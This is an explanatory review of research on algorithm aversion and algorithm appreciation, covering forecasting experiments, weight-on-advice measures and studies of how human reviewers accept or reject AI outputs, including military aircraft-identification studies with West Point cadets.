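# Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation as limits on human oversight

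## Two ways of misjudging an algorithm, and how each is measured

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as accurate. In algorithm appreciation, people give the same advice more weight when they believe it came from an algorithm than when they believe it came from a person. Psychologists have found both, mostly in experiments that ask people to forecast something or estimate a number with a computer's help. In this research, "algorithm" means any mechanical procedure for turning data into a judgment, from a points table that a clerk could add up by hand to today's large AI models.

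Both tendencies matter more in practice now that hospitals, courts, welfare agencies and software companies employ people to check what AI systems produce. Checkers discard correct work when they distrust a good system and let mistakes through when they defer to it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection inside EU institutions, warned in 2025 that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. The psychology of advice partly explains why.

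For decades researchers worried mainly about people rejecting good advice. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of expert judgment with simple statistical formulas. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formulas did at least as well in every one, yet most professionals went on using their own judgment. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The finding has held up since, but Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that it applies to problems with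 a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, where performance is averaged over many cases. Tasks with open-ended answers, such as writing a diagnosis or a piece of software, do not meet these conditions.

### The reviewer's four outcomes

A reviewer is a person who accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system produces or proposes to do. Examples are a radiologist who reads a scan alongside an AI tool's finding and a programmer who approves code that an AI agent wrote. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the wider activity, human oversight, as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its output or use creates a risk. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Reviewers need authority and time as well as insight to reduce harm, because noticing a mistake doesn't help if they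 have no power to stop it.

In its simplest form, the reviewer's task is to accept or reject an output without knowing whether it is right or wrong.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct acceptance | Over-rejection |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-acceptance | Caught error |

Over-acceptance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Over-rejection means rejecting one that is correct, or better than whatever replaces it. The second condition is needed because forecasts and estimates are almost never exactly right. Suppose a model predicts that an applicant will finish at the 70th percentile of the class, an admissions officer overrules it and writes down the 55th, and the student finishes at the 64th. The model missed by 6 points and the officer by 9, so the officer over-rejected. Many authors use other names for these two errors.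 Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace "misuse" and "disuse", or overreliance and underreliance, back to research on automation in the 1990s.

Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Because the two rates are calculated from different outputs, neither determines the other, and a reviewer can do badly on both. The base rate of errors is the share of all reviewed outputs that are wrong. It depends on the system and its work, not on who reviews it.

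The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones case by case, rather than trusting the system a lot or a little overall. Recht retells Meehl's example of a table showing that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the table, however good its record, and go back to using it once the leg has healed.

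### Attitudes, methods and single outputs

Research on how people treat algorithms mixes up what people say about algorithms, which method they would choose for a whole job, and what they do with a single output.

Researchers measure attitudes with questionnaires that ask how far someone would trust a human and an algorithm with the same task, then subtract one rating from the other. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) applies this measure to language models instead of people. It counts a gap in the human's favour as stated aversion and a gap in the algorithm's favour as appreciation. Such ratings are a weak guide to behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and that a person who distrusts a system may still have to rely on it. Ibrahim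 and colleagues add that people also rely on machines to save time or reduce their workload, reasons that have little to do with believing the machine is right.

The term "algorithm aversion" is based on a measure in which people choose between whole methods. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to tie a bonus to either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for every forecast in the round. Because people could not mix the two, the only sensible basis for choosing was which did better on average. The measure can therefore reveal a costly preference, but not whether anyone can spot a bad forecast. The experiments tested the effect of seeing the model err, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complain that later authors cite *Algorithm Aversion* as proof that people avoid algorithms in general.

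Reviewers seldom get that choice. Their employer has already decided to use the system, and they judge only its individual outputs. For them, the four outcomes are the direct measure. Evidence about attitudes or whole methods applies to their work only if we assume that people who prefer humans in general will also reject more outputs when reviewing them. That assumption is plausible, but it needs its own evidence.

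### Weight on advice

Accepting and rejecting are all-or-nothing acts. When the advice is a number, people can also move part of the way, and weight on advice measures how far they go:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, receives the advice "163 pounds", and changes the guess to 156.5. The guess has moved 6.5 of the 13 pounds toward the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. The formula is undefined when the first guess equals the advice. It gives a value below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when someone overshoots it, and Logg and colleagues reset such values to 0 or 1.

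People discount almost all advice. Logg and colleagues cite figures showing that people typically move 30 to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate, when averaging the two (a weight of 0.5) would generally serve them better. A low weight on an algorithm's advice could therefore reflect distrust of algorithms or attachment to one's own first guess. To separate these explanations, researchers give two groups the same number, labelled as a human's estimate for one group and an algorithm's for the other. Algorithm appreciation is the extra weight people give the number when it is labelled as an algorithm's.

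Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. It involves an error by definition, but algorithm appreciation may not. If the stranger in the photograph weighs 165 pounds, moving towards 163 improves the estimate, and a group that moves further because the advice is labelled as coming from an algorithm ends up more accurate. If the stranger weighs 148, the same movement makes the estimate worse, even though the weight on advice is still 0.5.

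The same person can show algorithm aversion and automation bias in a single week. A doctor shows aversion if they would rather have a colleague's second opinion than an AI tool's, although the tool is at least as accurate. The same doctor might show automation bias on a night shift with dozens of scans to clear, moving on from one because the tool marked nothing and missing a bleed they would have found by looking for another minute. The aversion is a preference about whom to ask when both are available, while the lapse came from time pressure and the absence of an alarm. *The EU AI Act*, a guide to the European law written for healthcare facilities, accordingly says training should counter both reflexive dismissal and blind acceptance.

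### Three reviewers with the same approval rate

An organisation can easily count how often its reviewers approve an AI system's outputs, but that count shows very little about how well they judge them. Suppose the system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong, a base rate of errors of 5%. Three reviewers, Anna, Boris and Clara, separately review all 1,000. Each approves 895 and rejects 105. Anna catches all 50 errors, Boris catches 10, and Clara, who has stopped reading and rejects at random, catches about 5.

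| | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct outputs rejected (of 950) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Errors left among the 895 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 55 | 100% | 5.8% | 0 |
| Boris | 10 | 95 | 20% | 10% | 40 |
| Clara | about 5 | about 100 | 10.5% | 10.5% | about 45 |

All three have an approval rate of 89.5%, so a manager who looks only at that figure cannot tell the best possible safeguard from no safeguard at all. Boris may be working hard, but his results are much closer to Clara's than to Anna's, with 40 over-acceptances and 95 over-rejections.

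Overall accuracy is also misleading when errors are rare. It counts all decisions alike, so a reviewer who never objects can score higher than one who catches errors. Anna makes the right decision on 945 outputs, the 50 errors she catches plus the 895 correct outputs she approves, while someone who approves everything unread makes the right decision on 950.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes the distinction. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separates this from the person's ability to tell cases apart. Either the wrong level of reliance or a poor ability to tell cases apart can reduce accuracy on its own, and the framework estimates both losses relative to the performance a rational decision-maker could expect on the same task. Anna, Boris and Clara follow the system equally often but differ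 in how well they tell cases apart.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking out a faint tone in noise, makes a similar cut. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to reviewers. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors. Response bias is how readily the person reports one, given the same evidence. The usual index of sensitivity, d′, converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve and subtracts:

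d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Clara's two rates are equal, so her d′ is zero. Boris's is −0.84 − (−1.28) = 0.44, which is low. If his manager tells him to be more suspicious, and he obeys without learning anything new about what errors look like, his response bias shifts but his sensitivity stays at 0.44. On the theory's standard assumptions (bell curves of equal width for correct and wrong outputs), he could raise his catch rate from 20% to about 67%, but only by rejecting 475 correct outputs, half of the total. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs, a reviewer needs better information, more time or more skill.

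The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, recommends measuring false alarms on work already known to be good, separately from misses, and then weighting the two by their harm. The same calculation applies to people. Compared with approving everything, Anna prevents 50 errors but makes 55 needless rejections, so her reviews are worthwhile if a missed error does slightly more harm than a needless rejection. Boris prevents 10 errors but makes 95 needless rejections, so a missed error has to do 9.5 times as much harm to justify using him, even if his time is free. For Clara, the required ratio is about 20. The actual ratio in a hospital may well be higher than that. This is an awkward result, because it means that high enough stakes can justify even random rejection, provided that someone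 competent rechecks whatever she rejects.

These measures all require knowing which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work only some errors come to light. A visible error is revealed by a failed test or by later feedback on the outcome. A silent error, such as faulty code that passes its tests, shows no sign in what the reviewer normally sees. If the reviewer accepts it, it may never be counted, which makes the catch rate look better than it is. One remedy is for the organisation to plant known errors among the items under review and count how many the reviewers find. The resulting figure is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones.

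Counting all four outcomes doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A radiologist who accepts a tool's wrong "clear" has over-accepted, even if they would have called the scan clear without it. To measure the AI's influence, researchers record a person's first answer before showing the advice. They can then measure how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this method and 20 recruited novices. Reviewers at work are often trained for the job and usually see the AI's output before forming a view, so rates from these experiments may not apply to them.

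The older measures are harder to apply to language models. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that acceptance and switching assume an output is either right or wrong, while a long generated answer may be sound in most of its claims, false in one and debatable in another. Weight on advice can measure partial reliance, but only when the advice is a number. For text and code, they suggest measures at several scales, such as how much of a draft remains after the user edits it or which parts of an answer the user keeps. For advice with no agreed right answer, they suggest checking whether the person reached their goal, weeks later if necessary. If every error counts equally, a reviewer who corrects eleven small slips in a report but misses the one false figure that matters has a catch rate of 92%.

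## Forecasters who saw a statistical model make mistakes

Until 2015, explanations of why people avoid good algorithms rested mostly on anecdote. Dietvorst and colleagues tested one such explanation, that people are willing to use an algorithm until they see it fail. In five studies, 2,367 people had to bet a small bonus on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's.

In three of the studies (1, 2 and 4), held in a laboratory at the Wharton business school, participants played an admissions officer. They read a few facts about a real past applicant to an MBA programme, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile at which that student had finished among classmates. In the other two (3a and 3b), held online, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing airline passengers in 2011, using facts such as the state's population and number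 of major airports. The model used the same facts as the participants.

Before the bet, the researchers randomly gave people one of four kinds of experience. One group made practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another watched the model's forecasts, also with the true answers. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Practice lasted 15 forecasts in the MBA task and 10 in the airline task. People then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus, which was up to $10 for forecasting ten students in the MBA task or up to $1 for forecasting one state in the airline task. Study 2 gave everyone both kinds of practice and varied the payment rule instead. In Study 4, the alternative to the model was an earlier participant's forecasts rather than people's own.

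The model was more accurate than human forecasters in every condition. Their average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. In Study 3b, which used the airline task, people were off by an average of 8.3 ranks and the model by 4.4. Of the 741 participants who saw both human and model forecasts, 610 (82%) saw the model do better during practice.

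Even so, people who watched the model were less willing to use it. *Reproducing the original findings*, a chapter of online course notes, reanalyses the original data for Study 3b, the largest of the five studies, and reports how many people in each group chose the model. The confidence ratings come from the original paper.

| What people saw before betting | Chose the model | Confidence in the model (1–5) | Confidence in themselves (1–5) |
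|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 145 of 267 (54%) | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) | 3.36 | 2.90 |

In the two groups that had not seen the model perform, 57% of participants bet on it, compared with 43% in the two groups that had. Seeing their own mistakes had no detectable effect on participants' choices. Even people who had seen the model outperform human forecasts were less likely to bet on it, although this difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a.

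### Does the same mistake cost an algorithm more?

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the result to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop trusting a satnav that picks a slow route to work, but keep trusting their own judgment after picking the same route. The confidence ratings fit this account. In all four studies that varied what people saw, watching the model lowered confidence in it. Watching the human lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, although the human made larger mistakes. Lower confidence in the model statistically accounted for part of the drop in people choosing it, but not all, since most people who were equally confident in both still bet on the human.

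There are reasons to doubt that people lose confidence in the model faster because it is a machine. In Studies 1, 3a and 3b the human forecaster was the participant, and people may be slow to lose faith in themselves whatever the alternative. Study 2 is consistent with this. When participants were paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easy target, they became more confident in themselves and fewer chose the model, but their confidence in the model stayed about the same. Study 4 is a cleaner test because the human forecaster was someone other than the participant. Seeing the model perform lowered average confidence in it by about 0.4 points, and seeing the human perform lowered average confidence in the human by about 0.2. Confidence still fell more for the model, but the gap was smaller than in Study 1, which used the same forecasts.

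People also overestimated the model by more than they overestimated themselves. The control group in Study 3b expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. They expected to place about 17 themselves, but people placed only 2. Those who had watched the model expected it to place around 15, which was lower but still far too high. Some of what looks like an unforgiving attitude may therefore be people correcting an initial overestimate.

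The MBA model was not very accurate in absolute terms. It missed by about 23 percentiles on average, while guessing 50 for every student would miss by about 25 if the students were spread evenly. Participants who saw 15 of its forecasts had good reason to think less of it, but those who expected a person to do better were wrong.

Another problem is that the human and the model in these studies made different errors of different sizes, so the claim about identical mistakes is an inference. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, came closer to testing it by showing 900 people identical records of eight successes and failures, described as an AI model's stock-market predictions, a human forecaster's predictions, or the results of dice rolls. After each record, people said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. If people penalized machines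 most for failures, the gap between their responses to good and bad records should have been widest for the AI. It was widest for the human, narrower for the AI and narrowest for the dice. This result makes it hard to treat the 2015 account as a general law, but it does not refute the account, because the design mixes credit for successes with blame for failures and the participants had no forecasts of their own to defend.

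In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) had participants forecast river levels over ten rounds with advice from either "an algorithm" or "an expert". The first piece of advice was badly wrong. Right after that error, the weight participants put on advice fell no more for the algorithm than for the expert. But the study had only 87 participants, so the estimate is compatible with a difference of about a quarter of the scale in either direction.

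The behaviour has held up better than the explanation for it. *Replication report resources*, from the same course notes, lists one published replication of the 2015 work. Jung and Seiter (2021) repeated Study 3b and found an effect of similar size. This matters because Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b partly to check that the Study 3a result was not a fluke, after getting weaker results in some similar earlier studies.

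However, the replicated finding is fairly specific. Most people in the control group chose the model, so the experiments show people losing an initial preference for an algorithm, not a standing dislike of algorithms. The experiments also differ from most reviewers' work because they offered an all-or-nothing choice and quick feedback. People learned the correct answer within seconds of each practice forecast, while a programmer who approves an AI agent's code may not find out whether it was sound until months later, if ever. The findings apply best to jobs where errors are visible and frequent, and where people can stop using the system altogether.

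### Preferring the method that might be exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offer a different explanation, which applies even when people have not seen the algorithm make a mistake. They argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so each extra unit of error matters less to them than the one before. An increase in error from 0 to 5 therefore feels much larger than an increase from 40 to 45.

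Suppose a model always misses by 20 points, while a human expert is exactly right half the time and misses by 50 the other half. The model has the smaller average error, 20 points against 25, but someone who cares mainly about being nearly perfect will choose the expert, because the model never comes that close. Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people preferred methods whose performance varied more, other things being equal. Participants were also less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict.

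The hope of a perfect answer cannot fully explain the 2015 results. In those studies, people in every condition thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. In Study 3b, watching the model still reduced support for it from 63% to 55% among people who thought it more likely than themselves to be perfect. That hope may explain more in fields such as investing or medicine, where even the best model is often wrong and an expert can point to a few spectacular successes. If so, better models will not remove the aversion in those fields, because much of the error comes from events no model can predict.

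### Letting people adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would tolerate an imperfect model if they could step in when they thought it was wrong. The 288 laboratory participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, after learning that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. About three quarters of them had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's, while the rest saw the model's forecasts and used them as they liked. Of those who had to choose, 32% chose the model when they could not alter its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

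The size of the permitted change hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a second study, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 71% when they could change forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and was 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. A change of 2 percentiles does little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5, so people can hardly have wanted the option in order to fix errors, and it seems to have been enough for them to have some say in the forecast.

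Those who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately, chiefly because more of them used it. In a third study, 818 people made a round of forecasts, learned how far they had missed, and picked a method for another round. More than 80% in every group picked one that used the model. People who chose to adjust within 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left the model alone (18.2). Those who adjusted without limit missed by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgment by 24.5. People who chose different methods may have differed in skill. But the researchers randomly assigned who could choose limited adjustment and who could choose unlimited adjustment, and people with the limited option did better.

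Letting people adjust forecasts may help for reasons that aren't specific to algorithms, since people seem reluctant to hand a decision over to anyone. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, permission to adjust raised the share who accepted the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who accepted another person's from 21% to 41%.

People's willingness to use a system is a poor guide to the quality of the final decisions. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) had 292 people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate human. There was no sign of algorithm aversion: 66% preferred the algorithm, and the share was 7 percentage points higher when people could monitor and adjust the recommendations. But accuracy fell, because people were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, which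 made their interventions worse targeted than random ones would have been.

The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. In the 2016 experiments, people who rejected the model used their own much worse forecasts instead, so anything that kept them with the model helped, even if their adjustments did little good. Sele and Chugunova's participants chose between equally accurate sources, so greater uptake alone could not improve accuracy, and the result depended on the quality of their interventions. Reviewers are usually closer to the second situation, because they seldom choose the system and contribute through the changes they make.

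### Showing people how the model works

If people distrust models because they cannot see how the models work, explaining a model might reduce aversion as much as letting people adjust its predictions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, with help from a model that was off by about 80 bicycles on average. Some participants could adjust the model's predictions and others could not. About half of each group saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the prediction.

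Letting people adjust the model's predictions had much the same effect as before. When they could change the predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not. The charts made little difference. Of those who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average error was also slightly lower with the charts (109 bicycles compared with 116), but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that it would take nearly 1,300 people to confirm such a small effect. People saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have a choice, and the charts described the model in general rather than explaining individual predictions. Explaining the prediction in a doubtful case might have more effect, but the experiment did not test this.

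A third group saw every prediction and could change it freely. Their forecasts were off by 100 bicycles on average, so their changes made the model's predictions less accurate overall. However, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. A few people can evidently improve on a good model's predictions when they can see them, but most who try cannot.

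### Planners who adjust demand forecasts

For decades, companies have used software to forecast how much of each product customers will buy, and have had planners adjust the forecasts before ordering stock. Unlike the laboratory participants, these planners know the trade, and they sometimes have information that the software lacks, such as a promotion planned for next month.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. Their increases were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism about sales.

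The difference in size probably matters because planners usually have a reason for making a large change, whereas a small one may be little more than tinkering. As in Meehl's broken leg example, a planner should overrule the software if they know about the promotion, but not merely because 1,040 seems a bit low.

Based on their experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues recommend letting forecasters make limited adjustments to a model's forecasts, partly because the limits keep people close to the model. They acknowledge that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. A cap of a few per cent would make planners more willing to use the software and limit the damage they could do. But it would still allow small, needless changes, and it would prevent planners from making a large correction for a promotion that the model had not taken into account.

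## The same advice labelled as human or algorithmic

Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same number and changed only its label, to keep people's attachment to their own opinions from affecting the comparison. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164) and guessed again, with a chance of a $10 bonus for an accurate final answer. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both labels were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

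People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically have moved to 152 with the algorithm label and to 149 with the human one. Confidence also rose more with the algorithm label. Before the advice, both groups put their chance of being within 10 pounds at about 71%. Afterwards, they put it at 80% with the algorithm label and 75% with the human one.

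People might expect a computer to be good at guessing a weight, so Logg and colleagues also tested matters of taste. In one experiment, participants predicted where songwould stand in the next week's *Billboard* chart. In another, they read a description of a man or woman and predicted how attractive and funny that person would find someone in a photograph, and how much the two would enjoy dinner together. In both experiments, participants relied more on advice labelled as algorithmic than on the same advice labelled as human.

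| Task | Who gave the advice, under the human label | Weight with human label | Weight with algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | Earlier participants, averaged | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart positions of songs | 275 earlier participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 48 earlier participants | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight, repeated | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Specialists did not predict this result. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the matchmaking experiment to 119 researchers, many recruited through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, and offered them a chance to win $100 for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice. People actually gave algorithmic advice more weight, by almost as much. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate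 than those of graduate students.

In all these experiments, though, the human advisers were ordinary participants in earlier studies. The results show that people preferred an algorithm to a stranger who was also guessing, which doesn't mean they would prefer it to a doctor or a senior colleague. The advice was also good, so moving towards it made people more accurate, and most should have moved further. In a later experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. They showed algorithm appreciation, giving the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's 0.24. But Logg and colleagues reckon that the best weight is about 0.5 for a single stranger's estimate and about 1 for the combined estimate of 314 people. By that standard, people underweighted the algorithm's advice far more than the stranger's.

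### People who trust their own judgment

Participants preferred algorithms less strongly when the alternative was their own judgment. Logg and colleagues reused the airline-passenger task from the 2015 experiments and had 403 people choose whose estimate would set their bonus, before they had seen any forecasts. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and in the other, 66% chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was practically the same in both groups (3.8 and 3.7 on a five-point scale), so the difference came from people rating their own estimates (2.9) above another participant's (2.5).

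Professional experience had a stronger effect. Seventy people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors, answered four questions alongside 301 members of the public. One was the earlier question about the photograph. For the others, participants estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labelled as algorithmic.

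This is weak evidence that experts lose accuracy by ignoring machines, although it is often taken as a warning about that. The professionals also discounted advice from people, so they did not show algorithm aversion in particular. Their accuracy score rests on only three forecasts, and the advice was badly off on one of them. It gave the sanctions a 12% chance, and they were imposed on 29 December, so ignoring it did little harm. Discounting advice lowers accuracy when the advice is good and protects it when the advice is bad, so with so few forecasts the result depends heavily on how good the advice happened to be.

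### Why the two sets of results agree

Logg and colleagues rightly see no conflict between their results and the 2015 experiments. Their participants never learned how accurate the advice was, whereas the aversion in 2015 appeared among people who had seen the model make mistakes. Together, the two papers suggest that people start out fairly willing to use an algorithm's advice and become less willing once they see it make mistakes.

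The measures differ too. Giving algorithmic advice a weight of 0.45 counts as appreciation if human advice gets only 0.30, but a person who moves 45% of the way towards the advice still relies slightly more on their own first guess. If they had to choose between their own judgement and the algorithm's, as in the 2015 experiments, they might well choose their own. The same attitude could therefore be classified as appreciation in one experiment and aversion in another.

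The comparison people faced explains only part of the gap. In one of the 2015 studies, the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, as in Logg's experiments, and support for the model still fell once people had watched it perform. The errors people have seen therefore seem to matter most. If so, a reviewer whose system makes mainly silent errors could stay as trusting as Logg's participants for a long time.

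### Friend or enemy aircraft

Both failures have killed people in military operations. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the accidents partly on the equipment and partly on an established practice of defaulting to its automatic settings.

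Horowitz and Kahn built a simple version of this task, in which the advice could be wrong. About 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from features such as the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. Once they had answered, most saw a recommendation from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and could change their answer. They were also told that the adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The recommendations were right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" AI was wrong roughly half the time, as was the one still being tested.

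People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured background by combining a short quiz with questions about people's experience of AI and how much they had heard about it. With other differences held constant, people at the bottom of this scale switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those at the top 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough about a technology to believe in it but not enough to doubt it. However, the result for the top of the scale is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

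Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got them all right. These rates include switches to both right and wrong answers. Among people who did poorly in practice, about half of the switches that changed the result were corrections for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps. However, people with more AI background may have differed in other ways, such as schooling, so the result does not show that a course on AI would have the same effect.

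### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
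|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets did clearly better on wrong advice. The percentages in the second row look small because they are shares of all rounds, including those where the AI was right. In the last row, which is closer to a true rate of over-acceptance, cadets gave up their own answer for a wrong one about once in every twelve chances, and the public more than once in six. Even these figures probably leave out some over-acceptances, because Kahn and colleagues appear to count people as rejecting bad advice if their first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it, which gave them no reason to switch.

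The high rates of over-rejection in the third row, for both groups, do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The count of 516 is about what one would expect if it included every easy round in which a cadet received AI advice. The AI was right in roughly half of those, or about 258 rounds, so the cadets "failed to follow" correct advice in 229 of them, nearly nine in ten. But they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly on their own, so in most of those 229 rounds they must have already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The true rate of over-rejection could be far below 44% of rounds, and one cannot tell from these figures whether it differs between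 cadets and the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets resisted wrong advice better because of their training, which includes courses on working with AI, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI, and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly, against 0.3% in the original survey. More cadets also disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the matched public leaned the other way. But in the statistical model behind the last row of the table, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model controlled for who was a cadet.

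A simpler explanation is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The matched public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, close to chance, and people who cannot do the task are unlikely to notice the AI's mistakes. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and came from nine countries, 72% of the cadets were men against 43% of the public, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The study did not assign AI training at random, so the effect of that training remains uncertain.

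The cadets paid attention to how the adviser was described. They switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the matched public made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human hardly affected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and in real life it would be sensible to trust a tested system more. In the experiment it didn't help the cadets, because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Similarly, a reviewer can judge a system's reputation reasonably and still need another way to tell which of its outputs are wrong.

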